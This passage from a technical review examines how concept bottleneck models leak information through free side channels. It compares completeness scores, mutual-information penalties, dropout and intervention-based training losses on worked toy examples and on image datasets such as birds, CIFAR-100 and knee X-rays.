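The same model can get different scores depending on the replacement value. Suppose the third attribute is present in 90% of inputs instead of half, and the channel records it as 1 or 0. If the tester averages the predictions over the channel's real values, bottleneck mode predicts "yes" whenever the named attributes disagree, and the score is 1/2 + 1/2 × 0.9 = 0.95. If the tester sets the channel to zero, bottleneck mode predicts "no" in those cases, and the score is 0.55.

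Zero is a poor replacement value here because it means "absent". Random noise can be worse, since it may be far from any input the task predictor was trained on. When Zabounidis and colleagues put random values in the channel of their bird model, accuracy fell to 4%, but some of that drop may have occurred because the values were unlike those in training.

Debot and Marra's definition avoids both problems by using the channel's own distribution, but their experiments depart from it. If the channel is a vector, averaging over its distribution means running the task predictor once for every training example, so they use a single average vector instead. There may be no real input that produces that vector. For example, a channel that is always −1 or +1 could average 0, and a neural task predictor that was never trained on a 0 there could output anything.

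With the penalty, Debot and Marra instead learn the replacement value during training, so the task predictor is trained to handle it. The penalised and unpenalised scores are therefore not strictly comparable, and some of the gap between them could come from the replacement. The test may also disadvantage models trained with dropout, which learn to handle a channel full of zeros but, by Debot and Marra's description, would be tested with the average vector. Drawing a few hundred real channel values from other inputs and averaging the resulting predictions would put all the models on the same footing with modest extra computation.

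For the Concept Memory Reasoner, the replacement changes what the model can compute. Its channel normally selects one rule. In bottleneck mode with a learned replacement, the model instead applies all its rules and predicts "yes" if any of them does, which no real channel value would make it do. Debot and Marra chose this because, with only one rule at a time, the model could compute no more from its concepts than a linear layer can.

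The table below gives the scores for three majority models under three kinds of replacement, with every attribute again present half the time. The third model's channel encodes whether the label matches the first attribute, so the task predictor outputs that attribute's value if they match and the opposite value if they don't.

| What the channel carries | Predictions averaged over the channel's values | One value drawn at random | Value guessed from the true concepts |
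|---|---|---|---|
| The third attribute | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The label | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.75 |
| Whether the label matches the first attribute | 0.75 | 0.63 | 0.75 |

With averaging, the third model scores as well as the first, although it uses the first attribute incorrectly, so a good score doesn't show that a model uses its concepts sensibly. The last column, which corresponds to an older measure, doesn't distinguish between the three models.

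### The completeness score

Havasi, Parbhoo and Doshi-Velez (2022), in *Addressing Leakage in Concept Bottleneck Models*, combined hard concepts with a channel of unlabelled yes/no values. After training, they fit a small network that guesses the channel's values from the concepts. A user can then choose between a prediction that uses the real channel and one that uses the guess, and so rests on the concepts alone. Their completeness score is

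C = I(Y;C) / I(Y;C,X)

where the C on the right stands for the concepts. It is the share of the available information about the label that the concepts contain. They estimate the top from predictions with the guessed channel and the bottom from predictions with the real one. In the majority example, the concepts give half a bit and the concepts and input together give one bit, so the score is 0.5.

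This measure works well as a test of the concept list. Havasi and colleagues tried it on the bird photographs and on hospital records. The hospital task was to predict a warning score from 0 to 15, using concepts such as "mild hypotension". They withheld groups of concepts from training, and the measure rose to 1 as they restored them. On the birds, it reached 1 before the accuracy achievable from true concepts had peaked. Their explanation is that a concept such as belly colour can help identify the species even when the photograph doesn't show the belly, while the measure covers only what the photograph could add.

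They also suggest that the score measures how much a model relies on its channel, but Debot and Marra dispute this. The majority model that copies the label from its channel gets 0.5, the same as the model that uses the channel only for the third attribute. When the named attributes agree, the network can guess the label from them, and the copying model outputs that guess. In the exclusive-or task, where the concepts determine the label, a linear layer that reads only the channel would have a completeness score of 1.

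The same objection applies to Havasi and colleagues' conclusion that the channel holds precisely the information missing from the concepts. Their models were as accurate as jointly trained soft models when given the real channel, and as accurate as hard models with no channel when given the guessed one. A channel that held the whole label would give the same two results. Their intervention experiment is better evidence. Correcting concepts helped the hospital models with a channel and a partial concept list as much as it helped a model trained on all the concepts. This could not happen if the task predictor merely copied the channel. On the bird data, corrections helped less when the model had only one or two groups of concepts.

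### A channel can be disentangled and still decide the answer

A channel that carries only the third attribute is completely disentangled, because that attribute is independent of the two named ones. Yet the channel determines the prediction whenever the two named attributes disagree, and flipping it would reverse half of the model's answers. The score of 0.75 makes this effect look smaller because the coin toss in bottleneck mode is sometimes right. If the task were to detect the third attribute, the same channel would determine every prediction.

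Disentanglement limits what a free channel contains, but the channel can still contain everything that matters for the task. Debot and Marra argue that disentanglement isn't necessary for representation interpretability either. A channel can duplicate every named concept without harm if the task predictor ignores it.

As in the exclusive-or task, disentangling can reduce accuracy even when the concepts already determine the label. If a model's channel selects a rule, disentangling would make that selection effectively random, and accuracy would collapse. The original model might have given the same answers with its channel disabled, in which case the developer would have lost accuracy to fix a dependence that didn't exist.

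### Weights, shares and corrections

Espinosa Zarlenga lists the task predictor's weights among the common proxies for interpretability. In the "Young" classifier they led to the right conclusion, but they are an unreliable measure of dependence because they ignore the scale of the inputs. Multiplying a channel neuron's output by 100 and dividing its weight by 100 makes the weight negligible but leaves every prediction unchanged. Debot and Marra compare the channel with the concepts by summing absolute weights, a method that has the same weakness unless the inputs have similar ranges, and that works only for linear task predictors.

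Kalampalikis and colleagues propose Concept Channel Importance, a measure that does not depend on scale. It uses SAGE values, which divide a model's predictive performance among its inputs. With just two groups of inputs, the value of the concepts is the average of what they add on their own and what they add once the channel is available. If the majority model's channel carries the third attribute, the concepts add 0.5 bits on their own and 0.81 once the channel is available, an average of 0.66. The channel adds 0.19 on its own and 0.5 once the concepts are available, an average of 0.34. The total is 1 bit, so the concepts' share is 0.66. For a model that copies the label from its channel, the share is 0 if the tester replaces missing inputs with unrelated ones.

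On the bird data, accuracy hardly changed when Kalampalikis and colleagues removed up to 55% of the concepts, but the concepts' share fell. On clothing photographs, they found that models with a higher share gained more from corrections. They recommend keeping the share above 0.5. That threshold is lenient, because the majority model's share is well above 0.5 even though the free channel decides half of its cases.

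Intervenability comes closest to testing dependence, since a task predictor that ignores the concepts cannot respond to a correction. However, a model can respond well to corrections and still rely heavily on its free channel. Intervenability also requires mistakes to correct, so if the concept predictor is perfect, both majority models have flat intervention curves, although the Sidechannel Independence Score still distinguishes them. Debot and Marra add that the curves depend on the architecture and on whether corrected values resemble those used to train the task predictor.

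Newer designs make the curves harder to interpret. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* describes a model in which the concepts and the channel share a joint normal distribution, so correcting a concept also shifts the channel values correlated with it. The paper evaluates the model by task accuracy, concept AUC and accuracy after corrections. Accuracy after corrections could rise even if the task predictor used only the channel, because the corrections also change the channel. Repeating the corrections with the channel held at an unrelated value would show how much of the gain comes from the concepts.

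## Training methods that keep the free channel apart from the named concepts

A channel that supplies the missing attribute and a channel that copies the label can have the same training loss, so a developer who wants the first has to change the training. Debot and Marra's penalty compares predictions made with and without the channel. Most other methods restrict the information that the named scores can carry or that the channel can share with them.

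### Hard concepts, a chain and a free channel

Havasi and colleagues train hard concepts and a yes/no channel by maximising

log p(c|x) + log E[p(y|c,z)]

where c stands for the true concept labels, z for the channel's yes/no values, and the average E runs over the values that the model considers likely for the input. The first term trains the concept predictor. The second trains the channel and the task predictor together. Yes/no values block gradients, so the method samples channel values and makes a sample more likely if it gave the correct label a high probability.

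Hard concepts stop leakage through the decimals of the named scores, but the second term doesn't stop the channel from copying the label. The channel's size doesn't prevent copying either. Havasi and colleagues used 20 yes/no values for the hospital records, where four are enough to identify one of 16 warning scores, and 100 for the birds, where eight are enough to identify one of 200 species.

Hard concepts have a second drawback when the predictor treats them as independent. Suppose a blurred photograph shows an animal with either fur or scales, each with probability one half. Sampling the two concepts independently will give both a quarter of the time and neither another quarter of the time. Havasi and colleagues therefore predict the concepts one after another, using the input and all the earlier concepts for each prediction. After predicting that the animal has fur, the model can then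 predict that it has no scales.

They first tested this chain without a free channel, on complete concept lists.

| Model | Hospital: all 22 concepts right | Hospital: warning score right | Birds: all 112 concepts right | Birds: species right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft, joint, λ = 1 | 38.7% | 48.0% | 47.7% | 75.4% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.1 | 35.6% | 48.0% | 47.9% | 82.7% |
| Soft, joint, λ = 0.01 | 32.1% | 47.9% | 0.1% | 82.1% |
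| Hard | 38.7% | 46.6% | 68.0% | 79.5% |
| Hard, with chain | 41.0% | 48.5% | 81.4% | 81.7% |

The chain closed most of the gap between hard and soft models on the bird data and all of it on the hospital records. The concept columns count an example as correct only if every concept is right. A model would score the reported 0.1% if it got each of 112 concepts right 94% of the time, with independent errors.

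The chain's lead on bird concepts probably also comes partly from the majority-vote labels. Each species has one fixed list of concepts, so a model that recognises the species gets all 112 right, and the chain's two bird figures are nearly identical. The comparison is also not entirely even, because the hard bird models had a two-layer task predictor and trained for 150 to 200 passes through the data, while the soft ones had a linear layer and trained for 60.

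The models differed more clearly when Havasi and colleagues corrected concepts. As they corrected more groups of concepts, the soft sequential and joint models got worse, while the hard models improved and the chain did best. Correcting a concept in a chain must also update the concepts that came before it. To do this, the model samples complete lists of concept values that contain the corrected value, then weights each list by the probability it would have given to that value. If a user sets "scales" to yes, lists that already had "fur" get almost no weight.

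The chain and the free channel add computing time. One pass through the hospital data took 27 seconds for the plain hard model, 173 with the chain, and 309 with the chain and the free channel. For the bird data, where the image network takes up most of the time, a pass took 51, 83 and 84 seconds respectively. Makonnen and colleagues note that a later design avoids the slow chain by learning a joint distribution over the concepts.

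Corrections mostly stayed effective in Havasi and colleagues' tests of models with a free channel, although Sun and colleagues cite that work when they write that the channel sacrifices interpretability and intervenability. Havasi and colleagues trained their task predictor on true concepts, which may have encouraged it to use them. This training can't fully explain why corrections still worked, since Zabounidis and colleagues also trained on true concepts and got a bird model that depended almost entirely on its channel.

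### Penalising what the channel shares with the concepts

A more direct method adds a penalty, γ·I(C;Z), for the mutual information between the named concepts C and the channel Z. In the majority task, a channel that copies the label has half a bit of mutual information with the two named attributes, because they determine the label half the time. A channel that carries the third attribute has no mutual information with them. If both solutions have the same task loss, any positive γ gives the channel that carries the third attribute a lower total loss.

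Penalising correlation would also exclude the label, but it allows more of the alternatives. The table compares four channels, each of which allows perfect accuracy if the task predictor is flexible enough. The last column gives the share of inputs the model answers correctly after someone flips the first attribute and leaves the channel unchanged.

| What the channel carries | Squared correlations with the two named attributes, summed | Information shared with them | Right after the flip |
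|---|---|---|---|
| The third attribute | 0 | 0 bits | 100% |
| The label, which the task predictor copies | 0.5 | 0.5 bits | 50% |
| Whether the label matches the first attribute | 0 | 0.31 bits | 50% |
| Whether the third attribute matches the first | 0 | 0 bits | 50% |

The third row shows why decorrelation is weaker than independence. The label matches each attribute three-quarters of the time, whether that attribute is present or absent. Neither attribute alone predicts the match, but the two together do, because a match is certain when they agree. A penalty on correlations between single concepts and the channel misses this joint dependence, as would a mutual-information penalty applied to one concept at a time.

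Even full independence doesn't rule out the fourth row. Suppose all three attributes are present and someone changes the first to absent. The channel still indicates that the third matches the first, so the task predictor treats the third as absent too and outputs no, although two of the three are present.

The required penalty weight γ depends on whether the task predictor learns from true or predicted concepts. Suppose the channel is wrong for 10% of inputs. With true concepts, the best task predictor has a loss of 0.23 bits whether the channel carries the third attribute or the label, so a tiny γ is enough to make the third attribute the better choice. With predicted concepts that are also wrong 10% of the time, the loss is 0.36 bits if the channel carries the label and 0.54 bits if it carries the third attribute, so γ must be about 0.7 or more.

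Zabounidis and colleagues tried three ways of reducing the overlap. In all three, they trained the task predictor on true concepts, which is the favourable case.

The first method whitens the concept and channel values together, but only partially, because thorough whitening can destabilise training. The second adds the squared covariances between concepts and channel nodes to the loss. The printed formula, presumably by mistake, leaves out the pairing of each concept with the channel node of the same number, so the first node could copy the first concept without penalty. Generative models use similar orthogonality losses.

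The third estimates mutual information with a helper network q, which learns to predict the channel's values from the concepts. The penalty is

E[log q(z|c)] for matching pairs − E[log q(z|c)] for mismatched pairs

where a matching pair takes c and z from the same input and a mismatched pair takes them from different inputs. If the concepts reveal nothing about the channel, the helper does equally well on both and the penalty is zero. A poor helper that ignores the concepts also gives zero, so the method can remove only the overlap that the helper finds.

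### Tests with the wrong concepts and the wrong channel

Zabounidis and colleagues ran the same three tests on the penalised models as on their basic free-channel model, since each test reveals something the others can miss. The tests used true concepts, another image's concepts and a random channel, respectively.

Their clearest test of an incomplete concept list uses CIFAR-100, whose 100 classes fall into 20 groups, such as fish and flowers, that serve as the named concepts. Each group contains five classes, so a model without a free channel can reach at most 20% accuracy. Identifying the class takes 6.6 bits, of which the group supplies 4.3. A channel that encodes the whole class shares those 4.3 bits with the concepts, while one that encodes only the class's position within its group shares none.

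| Data | Penalty | Accuracy, no intervention | With true concepts | With another image's concepts | With a random channel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | None | 60% | 72% | 59% | 2% |
| CIFAR-100 | Mutual information | 60% | 83% | 8% | 11% |
| Birds | None | 79% | 93% | 75% | 4% |
| Birds | Mutual information | 76% | 96% | 19% | 44% |
| Knee X-rays | None | 72% | 78% | 67% | 46% |
| Knee X-rays | Mutual information | 67% | 94% | 40% | 66% |
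| Birds, labels not majority-voted | None | 76% | 77% | 74% | 2% |
| Birds, labels not majority-voted | Mutual information | 73% | 75% | 54% | 5% |

On CIFAR-100 the penalty worked much as intended. Accuracy didn't change, and correcting the group helped more than it did without the penalty. When the group was taken from a random image, accuracy fell to 8%. That is close to the roughly 5% expected if the free channel carried only which of the group's five classes was correct, since a random image has the right group one time in twenty.

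The bird and knee concept lists are complete, so a well-separated channel has nothing to add. Replacing the channel's values with random ones lowered the penalised knee model's accuracy only from 67% to 66%, so the model hardly used its channel. But the knee bottleneck with no channel had reached 69%, so the developer would do better to leave the channel out of that model. The penalised bird model was one point more accurate than the bird bottleneck with no channel, but it still identified 19% of species from the wrong concepts, so much of the overlap between channel and concepts remained.

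On the birds, whitening and the mutual-information penalty both gave 96% accuracy with true concepts. But the whitened model still got 60% right with another bird's concepts, so it could mostly do without correct ones. Correcting concepts would not have revealed this, because the model also used correct concepts when it had them. On CIFAR-100, neither whitening nor the covariance penalty reduced the 59% accuracy with the wrong group, and whitening lowered accuracy with the true group to 68%.

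Zabounidis and colleagues also varied the size of the channel from 1 to 64 nodes. On CIFAR-100, accuracy with true concepts kept rising with channel size under the mutual-information penalty. In the unpenalised and covariance-penalised models, it peaked at about two nodes and then fell, so a very small channel is a crude substitute for the mutual-information penalty.

They also checked whether measured overlap predicts how much corrections help. On CIFAR-100, with channels of 8 to 32 nodes, estimated mutual information explained 79% to 88% of the variation in accuracy when the model was given the true concepts, while correlation explained at most 13%. On the bird data, neither measure was consistently better, so developers can't rely on a low overlap estimate in place of the intervention tests.

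The published successor, *Disentangled Concept-Residual Models* (Zabounidis, Oguntola and colleagues, 2026), extends the work to the CelebA faces and AA2, a set of animal photographs. It reports that in ordinary models the free channel overlaps heavily with the concepts on the five datasets, and that the mutual-information penalty restores reliance on the concepts and robustness under intervention "without sacrificing predictive performance". The earlier figures support the last claim for CIFAR-100, but elsewhere accuracy fell by three to five points. On complete concept lists, some of the lost accuracy came from the duplication that the penalty is meant to remove.

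### Switching the channel off at random

Kalampalikis and colleagues use a simpler procedure in their model, CREAM. It has a fixed graph that determines which concepts may affect which classes, so that "tops", for instance, cannot count towards "sneaker". The graph governs the named concepts. To restrain the free channel, training switches the whole of it off at random. If this happens with probability p, the average task loss is

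(1 − p) · L(y; c, z) + p · L(y; c, 0)

In the majority task, a model that only copies the label through the free channel has to guess at random when the channel is off, and loses one bit each time. A model that falls back on the two named attributes loses half a bit. With a dropout probability of p = 0.2, the average losses are 0.2 and 0.1 bits, so dropout rules out a task predictor that never learned to use the concepts.

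It doesn't rule out a channel that carries the label. A flexible task predictor can copy the channel when it is on and use the concepts when it is off, which also gives a loss of 0.1 bits. Correcting a concept would then not change the prediction in normal use. Replacing this model's channel with zeros would give a Sidechannel Independence Score of 0.75, the same as for a channel that carries the third attribute. Replacing it with real values from other inputs would give 0.5, which would reveal the copying.

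A linear task predictor is less able to do this because it applies the same concept weights whether the channel is on or off. Corrections therefore always change its total score, though a large enough channel weight can still outweigh them.

The published results are consistent with dropout being a partial remedy. As Kalampalikis and colleagues removed bird concepts, CREAM relied on its free channel in their place despite the dropout, and Debot and Marra's direct penalty reduced dependence on the channel more than dropout did. Dropout is an easy first step because it requires no helper network or estimate of mutual information.

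### Removing extra information from the concepts' own scores

If the named scores leak, separating the channel from the true concepts solves only half the problem. Almudévar and colleagues work on the other half with what they call minimal concept bottleneck models. Write Zⱼ for the representation of concept j and Cⱼ for its true label. Training minimises

task loss + β · Σ concept losses + γ · Σ I(Zⱼ;X|Cⱼ)

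The last term is the information that each representation Zⱼ holds about the input once the true concept is known. The concept loss makes Zⱼ encode all of the concept, and this term keeps it from encoding anything else.

To estimate this term, the model maps each input to a distribution over values of Zⱼ, and a second network predicts that distribution from the concept label alone. The penalty is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two distributions, which measures how much one differs from the other. This average is never smaller than the mutual information. Training pulls all the birds with hooked beaks towards one distribution and all the others towards a second. A correction can then insert a value from the distribution for "yes" or "no", whereas Koh and colleagues had to pick a percentile.

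Suppose a majority model has no free channel and γ is measured against a task loss with weight 1. If the first attribute's score also carries the label, it contains 0.81 bits beyond its concept and reduces task loss by half a bit. This leak lowers the total loss as long as γ is below about 0.6. Fainter leaks can lower it at somewhat higher weights, but none can when γ is above 1, because leaked information can't reduce task loss by more bits than it contains. Above that weight, the model has only its two attributes to predict from and reaches 75% accuracy.

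A free channel would remove that limit. But the penalty applies only to the named scores, so it doesn't stop such a channel from copying the label. Combining a minimal bottleneck with a penalty on the channel's overlap would address both the named scores and the channel, but it would require tuning two weights.

The penalty can also discourage the best estimate of a concept. In the earlier example of birds whose tails are never visible, the best estimate of tail colour also reveals wing colour. It carries 0.72 bits of information beyond the true tail label but reduces the concept loss by only 0.28 bits. If β and γ are equal and we ignore the task loss, the model gets a lower loss by giving every bird a 50% chance of a black tail. A developer may prefer that to a tail score that actually reflects wing colour, but it makes the concept predictions less useful.

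### What separation costs, and what it leaves open

Correlated concepts cause a similar problem for the channel. If the majority task is changed so that the third attribute matches the first in 80% of inputs, a channel that carries the third attribute shares 0.28 bits with the named concepts and is penalised for it. A channel that carries *whether the third attribute matches the first* shares no information with them, and a flexible task predictor can still recover the third attribute from it. The penalty therefore favours encoding the match over encoding the attribute, which a person would recognise. A linear task predictor can't recover the attribute from the match, so a developer who uses one has to accept either some overlap or lower accuracy.

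Real concept lists contain many such correlations. *Residual Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* gives the example of the colours of a bird's breast and underparts, and argues that the channel should be neither independent of the concepts nor redundant with them. Its design models the dependence explicitly rather than trying to remove it. This is reasonable when a missing attribute is naturally tied to a named one, but it gives up the simple target of zero shared information.

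Separation also relies on the concepts being worth using. When Zabounidis and colleagues trained on bird labels without the majority vote, the annotations were so noisy that the unpenalised model made little use of them. The penalty made the model rely on them more, and accuracy fell both without intervention and with the labels supplied. They conclude that disentangling only hurts in such cases.

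None of these methods determines what the channel contains. On CIFAR-100, the ideal separated channel carries a number from one to five that identifies the class within its group, so the same value could mean "shark" among the fish and "rose" among the flowers. A recognisable attribute such as redness would be easier to interpret, but it would also carry information about the group, since flowers are red more often than fish. Havasi and colleagues suggest inspecting the unlabelled values and adding any that match a recognisable concept to the list of named concepts, but they accept that some may match none.

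The channel can also be independent of every concept and still carry information the developer would reject. Suppose one hospital treats the more severe arthritis cases, and its scanner leaves a faint mark on the X-rays. If the mark predicts severity but is independent of the named concepts in the training data, no penalty on overlap will remove it. The model would then perform well until the scanner changed. *Avoiding Leakage Poisoning* (2025) reports a broader version of this weakness, in which models that let information bypass their concepts perform well on familiar inputs and poorly on shifted ones, even after their concepts are corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga instead leaves the extra information in place and trains the model to predict well once its concepts have been corrected.

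## The argument that leakage can be harmless

Most methods so far try to remove or contain information from outside the named concepts. Espinosa Zarlenga argued at the ICML 2026 machine-learning conference that this is the wrong goal for most real tasks. He argues that concept sets are usually incomplete, so an accurate model has to use this information. He assumes that developers won't give up much accuracy for interpretability, and cites user studies in which people put accuracy first. On this view, some leakage is unavoidable, and what matters is whether it does harm.

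He groups the objections to leakage into three claims: that it stops corrections from working, makes models less interpretable, and makes them unsafe. He disputes the first two and sets the third aside. He also counts a free channel as leakage, since he treats it as a representation that all the concepts share. Much of his argument therefore defends free channels.

### Sufficiency and localisation

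The definition of benign leakage splits each concept's representation Ĉᵢ into two parts. A correction replaces the first part, C̄ᵢ, and leaves the second, Rᵢ, alone. In a hybrid model, C̄ᵢ is the named score and the free channel plays the role of Rᵢ for every concept. Writing R for all the second parts together and C₋ᵢ for all the concepts except i, the two conditions are:

Sufficiency: I(Y;R|C) ≈ I(Y;X|C)

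Localisation: I(Y;C̄ᵢ|Rᵢ,Ĉ₋ᵢ) ≈ I(Y;Cᵢ|C₋ᵢ)

Sufficiency means that R supplies all the information about the label that is in the input but not in the named concepts. Localisation means that the replaceable part of a concept adds as much information about the label to the rest of the model as the true concept adds to the other true concepts. If the channel already held everything the concept could contribute, the named score would add nothing.

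In the majority example, the input holds half a bit of information about the label that the two named attributes lack. The second attribute alone leaves 0.811 bits of uncertainty about the label, and the two together leave 0.5, so the first adds 0.311 bits. The table applies both conditions to the four channels compared earlier, assuming the named scores are always correct. Its figures are calculated from the example, not taken from Espinosa Zarlenga's paper.

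| What the channel carries | Sufficiency (target 0.5 bits) | Localisation, first attribute (target 0.311) | Localisation, second attribute (target 0.311) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The third attribute | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| The label | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Whether the label matches the first attribute | 0.5 | 0.689 | 0 |
| Whether the third attribute matches the first | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

All four channels are sufficient, so localisation has to separate the good channels from the bad ones. It ranks the third attribute above the label, with a miss of 0.189 bits against 0.311. But even the intended solution misses the target. The target measures what the first attribute adds to the second, while the model's figure measures what the first attribute adds to the second and third together. The two differ because the first attribute decides the answer more often once the third is known. The same mismatch can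 occur whenever a missing attribute interacts with a named one.

The definition gives no tolerance for "≈", so a miss of 0.189 bits may or may not satisfy it. Requiring equality would be worse, because a channel that carried the third attribute and also revealed the label on a random 38% of inputs would meet both conditions exactly. One could instead compare the model with the information the true concept adds once the missing attributes are known, which is 0.5 bits here, but in a real task nobody knows what the missing attributes are. The conditions also do not distinguish the first row from the last, even though a model with the last channel gives the wrong answer half the time after someone flips the first attribute.

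Espinosa Zarlenga presents benign leakage as something a model needs to be both accurate and correctable, but he doesn't claim that the conditions are enough to make corrections work. A hybrid model keeps its named scores and its channel in separate units, yet its task predictor may still ignore the scores. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues, 2026), which he co-wrote, proves that corrections can make predictions worse even when localisation holds exactly and sufficiency very nearly holds.

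### Training with every concept corrected

To encourage benign leakage, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a loss that measures how well the model predicts the label after someone has corrected all its concepts:

L_int = E[−log p(y|c,R)]

For a hybrid model, the developer replaces the named scores with the true values c during training, leaves the channel unchanged, and computes the usual task loss. The developer then adds this loss to the ordinary joint loss with a weight λ_int. The extra term needs only one more pass through the task predictor, and it lengthened the training of a concept embedding model by about 10%.

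Minimising this loss maximises sufficiency. The best possible task predictor has an average loss equal to the uncertainty about the label that remains once c and R are known, and

H(Y|C,R) = H(Y|C) − I(Y;R|C)

The data fix the first term on the right, so the loss can fall only if I(Y;R|C) rises. In the majority example, the first term is half a bit, and a channel that carries the third attribute reduces the loss to zero.

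The proof assumes that corrections replace only the concept's own part of the representation, and that the task predictor can represent the true relationship. It doesn't show that the loss produces this localisation, and in the majority example the loss need not do so. As calculated earlier for a channel that is wrong 10% of the time, the loss with true concepts is the same whether the channel carries the third attribute or the label, while the ordinary task loss is lower when it carries the label.

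The new loss does change the task predictor. Suppose again that each named score is wrong for 10% of inputs, and so is the channel. When both named scores contradict a channel that carries the label, the evidence on each side is equally strong, so the ordinary task loss is the same whichever side the predictor follows. Any positive λ_int breaks the tie in favour of the concepts, because when the true concepts agree, they always give the correct label. The best predictor then follows the named attributes when they agree and the channel when they disagree.

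| What the channel carries | No correction | First attribute corrected | Both named attributes corrected |
|---|---|---|---|
| The third attribute | 86.4% | 90.5% | 95.0% |
| The label, without the new loss (copied) | 90.0% | 90.0% | 90.0% |
| The label, with the new loss | 90.0% | 92.5% | 95.0% |

This result partly supports the argument, since a model whose channel contains the whole answer can still learn to respond to corrections. Leakage therefore doesn't have to make a model uncorrectable. The result also limits what can be concluded from a rising intervention curve, because the model whose channel carries the label has the better curve until the last correction.

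### The experiments on birds with 22 concepts

Espinosa Zarlenga tested the loss on an incomplete version of the bird dataset. The usual 112 concepts fall into 28 groups, such as wing colour and size. He kept seven random groups, 22 concepts in all, and corrected a whole group at a time. The models used a small image network, ResNet-18, and a linear task predictor. His baseline was an independently trained bottleneck, which he treats as having minimal leakage because its task predictor learned only from true concept labels.

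Without the new loss, how well models responded to interventions depended on their design. Concept embedding models trained with random corrections responded well, as did hybrid models with a small channel. Hybrid models with 500 free units, joint models that passed on logits, and concept embedding models trained without random corrections barely responded. With all 112 concepts, every one of these designs responded to some degree, so an incomplete concept set seems to be a large part of the problem.

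Adding the loss made all these models responsive. For the hybrid model with 500 free units, this is a clear advance on RandInt's random corrections, which earlier work found did not make it responsive. *Concept Embedding Models* also reports that random corrections made ordinary bottlenecks perform worse on CelebA, where the concepts are incomplete, and only slightly better on the bird data, where they are complete. It attributes this to the corrections acting like dropout, so that the task predictor learns to depend less on any single concept.

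Before any correction, the hybrid model with the new loss classified 73.31% of birds correctly, compared with 47.61% for the leak-free baseline. The two models recognised their concepts almost equally well, with average AUCs of 93.65% and 93.90%. After several corrections, the hybrid was more accurate than the baseline with every concept corrected. Espinosa Zarlenga takes this as a sign that the hybrid was still using information from outside the concepts.

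He then compared the task predictors. For each species, he listed the five inputs with the largest weights in each model and counted how many appeared on both lists. On average, the hybrid shared 4.31 of its five with the baseline. Two baselines trained from different random starting points shared 4.45, and a hybrid trained without the new loss shared only 2.01 with the baseline. Five inputs chosen at random from the hybrid's 522 would have matched 0.05 of the baseline's five on average, so chance does not explain the overlap. The pattern held when he compared longer lists.

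He concludes from this that the leaky model uses its concepts in much the same way as the leak-free one. He then asks why people who are willing to call the leak-free model interpretable shouldn't say the same of the leaky one.

He repeated the intervention experiments on four more tasks, including animal photographs with only 9 of 85 concepts and CIFAR-10 with 143 automatically generated concepts. On all four, models whose extra information survives a correction became highly responsive. On SUN, a dataset of scenes with 717 classes and only about 20 images per class, he also trained versions that randomly switched off 75% of the free units to keep the channel from memorising the training images.

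On the animal photographs, ordinary joint bottlenecks trained with the new loss beat the leak-free baseline before any correction, but lost accuracy as corrections began. Their extra information is in the scores for the named concepts, so each correction overwrites some of it. In such a model R is empty, and once every concept is corrected the task predictor receives only the true concepts. Leakage through ordinary soft scores, the kind seen in the parity and knee experiments, therefore cannot satisfy the sufficiency condition when the concept set is incomplete.

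### Why the concepts might stay in their own scores

The new loss doesn't guarantee localisation, but Espinosa Zarlenga hypothesises that training should still tend towards it because networks prefer simple solutions. If training keeps supplying the true value of "black wings" in that concept's place, the task predictor can read it there, and the rest of the model only has to supply the other information the task needs. This looks simpler than ignoring the value, which would require the model to recognise black wings itself, store the result somewhere in the channel, and supply the other information as well.

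His most striking evidence for it is a network trained with no concept loss. He chose 22 units in its second-to-last layer, assigned one to each concept, and overwrote them with the true concept values when computing L_int. The network learned to respond to corrections. The 22 units also came to track their assigned concepts, with an average AUC of 80.79%, although no term in the loss directly rewarded this. A plausible explanation is that the same weights have to work with both the true values and the units' outputs, so the ordinary task loss falls if the outputs resemble the true values.

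This shows that the loss can move concept information towards an assigned place. The network still received concept labels, because training inserted them as corrections, so the concepts didn't emerge unsupervised. Its AUC of about 81% was also well below the 94% that models with a concept loss reached.

More importantly, a high AUC shows that the unit contains the concept, but localisation also requires that the channel not duplicate it. Duplication may be easy in a hybrid model because the named scores and the free units are outputs of the same image network, so the channel can already use the features that identify black wings.

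Research on simplicity doesn't clearly favour the named concepts either. In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) counted a feature as simpler if a decision boundary using it needed fewer straight pieces to separate the classes. In one dataset, each image joined a handwritten 0 to a photograph of a car, or a 1 to a photograph of a truck. Either half was enough to tell the classes apart, but networks relied only on the digit. In some synthetic datasets, networks relied on the simplest feature even when more complex ones predicted the label better. In bird images, this bias would favour whichever clue was simplest, which could be a named concept or a watery background.

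The preference may also change with the amount of data. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) models training as a search for the shortest combined description of the rule and the data. Under this model, a complex rule is favoured only when there are enough examples for its better predictions to make up for its length. The theory predicts that networks move from simple shortcuts to complex features as data accumulate, and networks did so on a partly synthetic benchmark. Training might therefore favour a different solution on a million bird photographs than on 11,788.

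The experiments by Zabounidis and colleagues described earlier are also a direct counterexample. They trained their task predictor and channel on true concept labels, which amounts to minimising L_int for the label prediction. On CIFAR-100, the unpenalised model became more accurate when given the true groups, so it was correctable. But giving it the group of another random image barely lowered its accuracy, so its channel must have held most of the information about the group as well. The preference for simplicity did not produce localisation there, and a penalty on shared information came much closer to doing so. Unlike these models, Espinosa Zarlenga's also keep the ordinary task loss, but it's hard to see why that would discourage duplication, since predicted concepts are less reliable than true ones.

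### What the five largest weights leave out

The overlap in the largest weights is good evidence that the hybrid's task predictor ranks the named concepts sensibly, but it reveals little about how much the prediction depends on the channel. Suppose each of the five largest weights for a species is 1, and each of the 500 channel weights is 0.05. No channel weight is close to the five largest, yet the channel's weights add up to 25 and the five concepts' weights to 5. The real weights may be very different, but comparing only the largest ones cannot rule out such a case. Debot and Marra's total of absolute weights would reveal it, although that measure also ignores how large the channel's values are.

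The accuracy figures are more informative. The hybrid is 25.7 points more accurate than the baseline, so it is right and the baseline wrong on at least 25.7% of the test photographs. These photographs make up at least 35% of the hybrid's correct answers. Better concept recognition can't explain them, since the hybrid's concept AUC is slightly lower. The baseline's task predictor may do slightly worse because it was trained on true concept labels but receives predicted ones, but the hybrid's lead over a fully corrected baseline shows that this is not the main reason. Most of the gap must come from information outside the named concepts.

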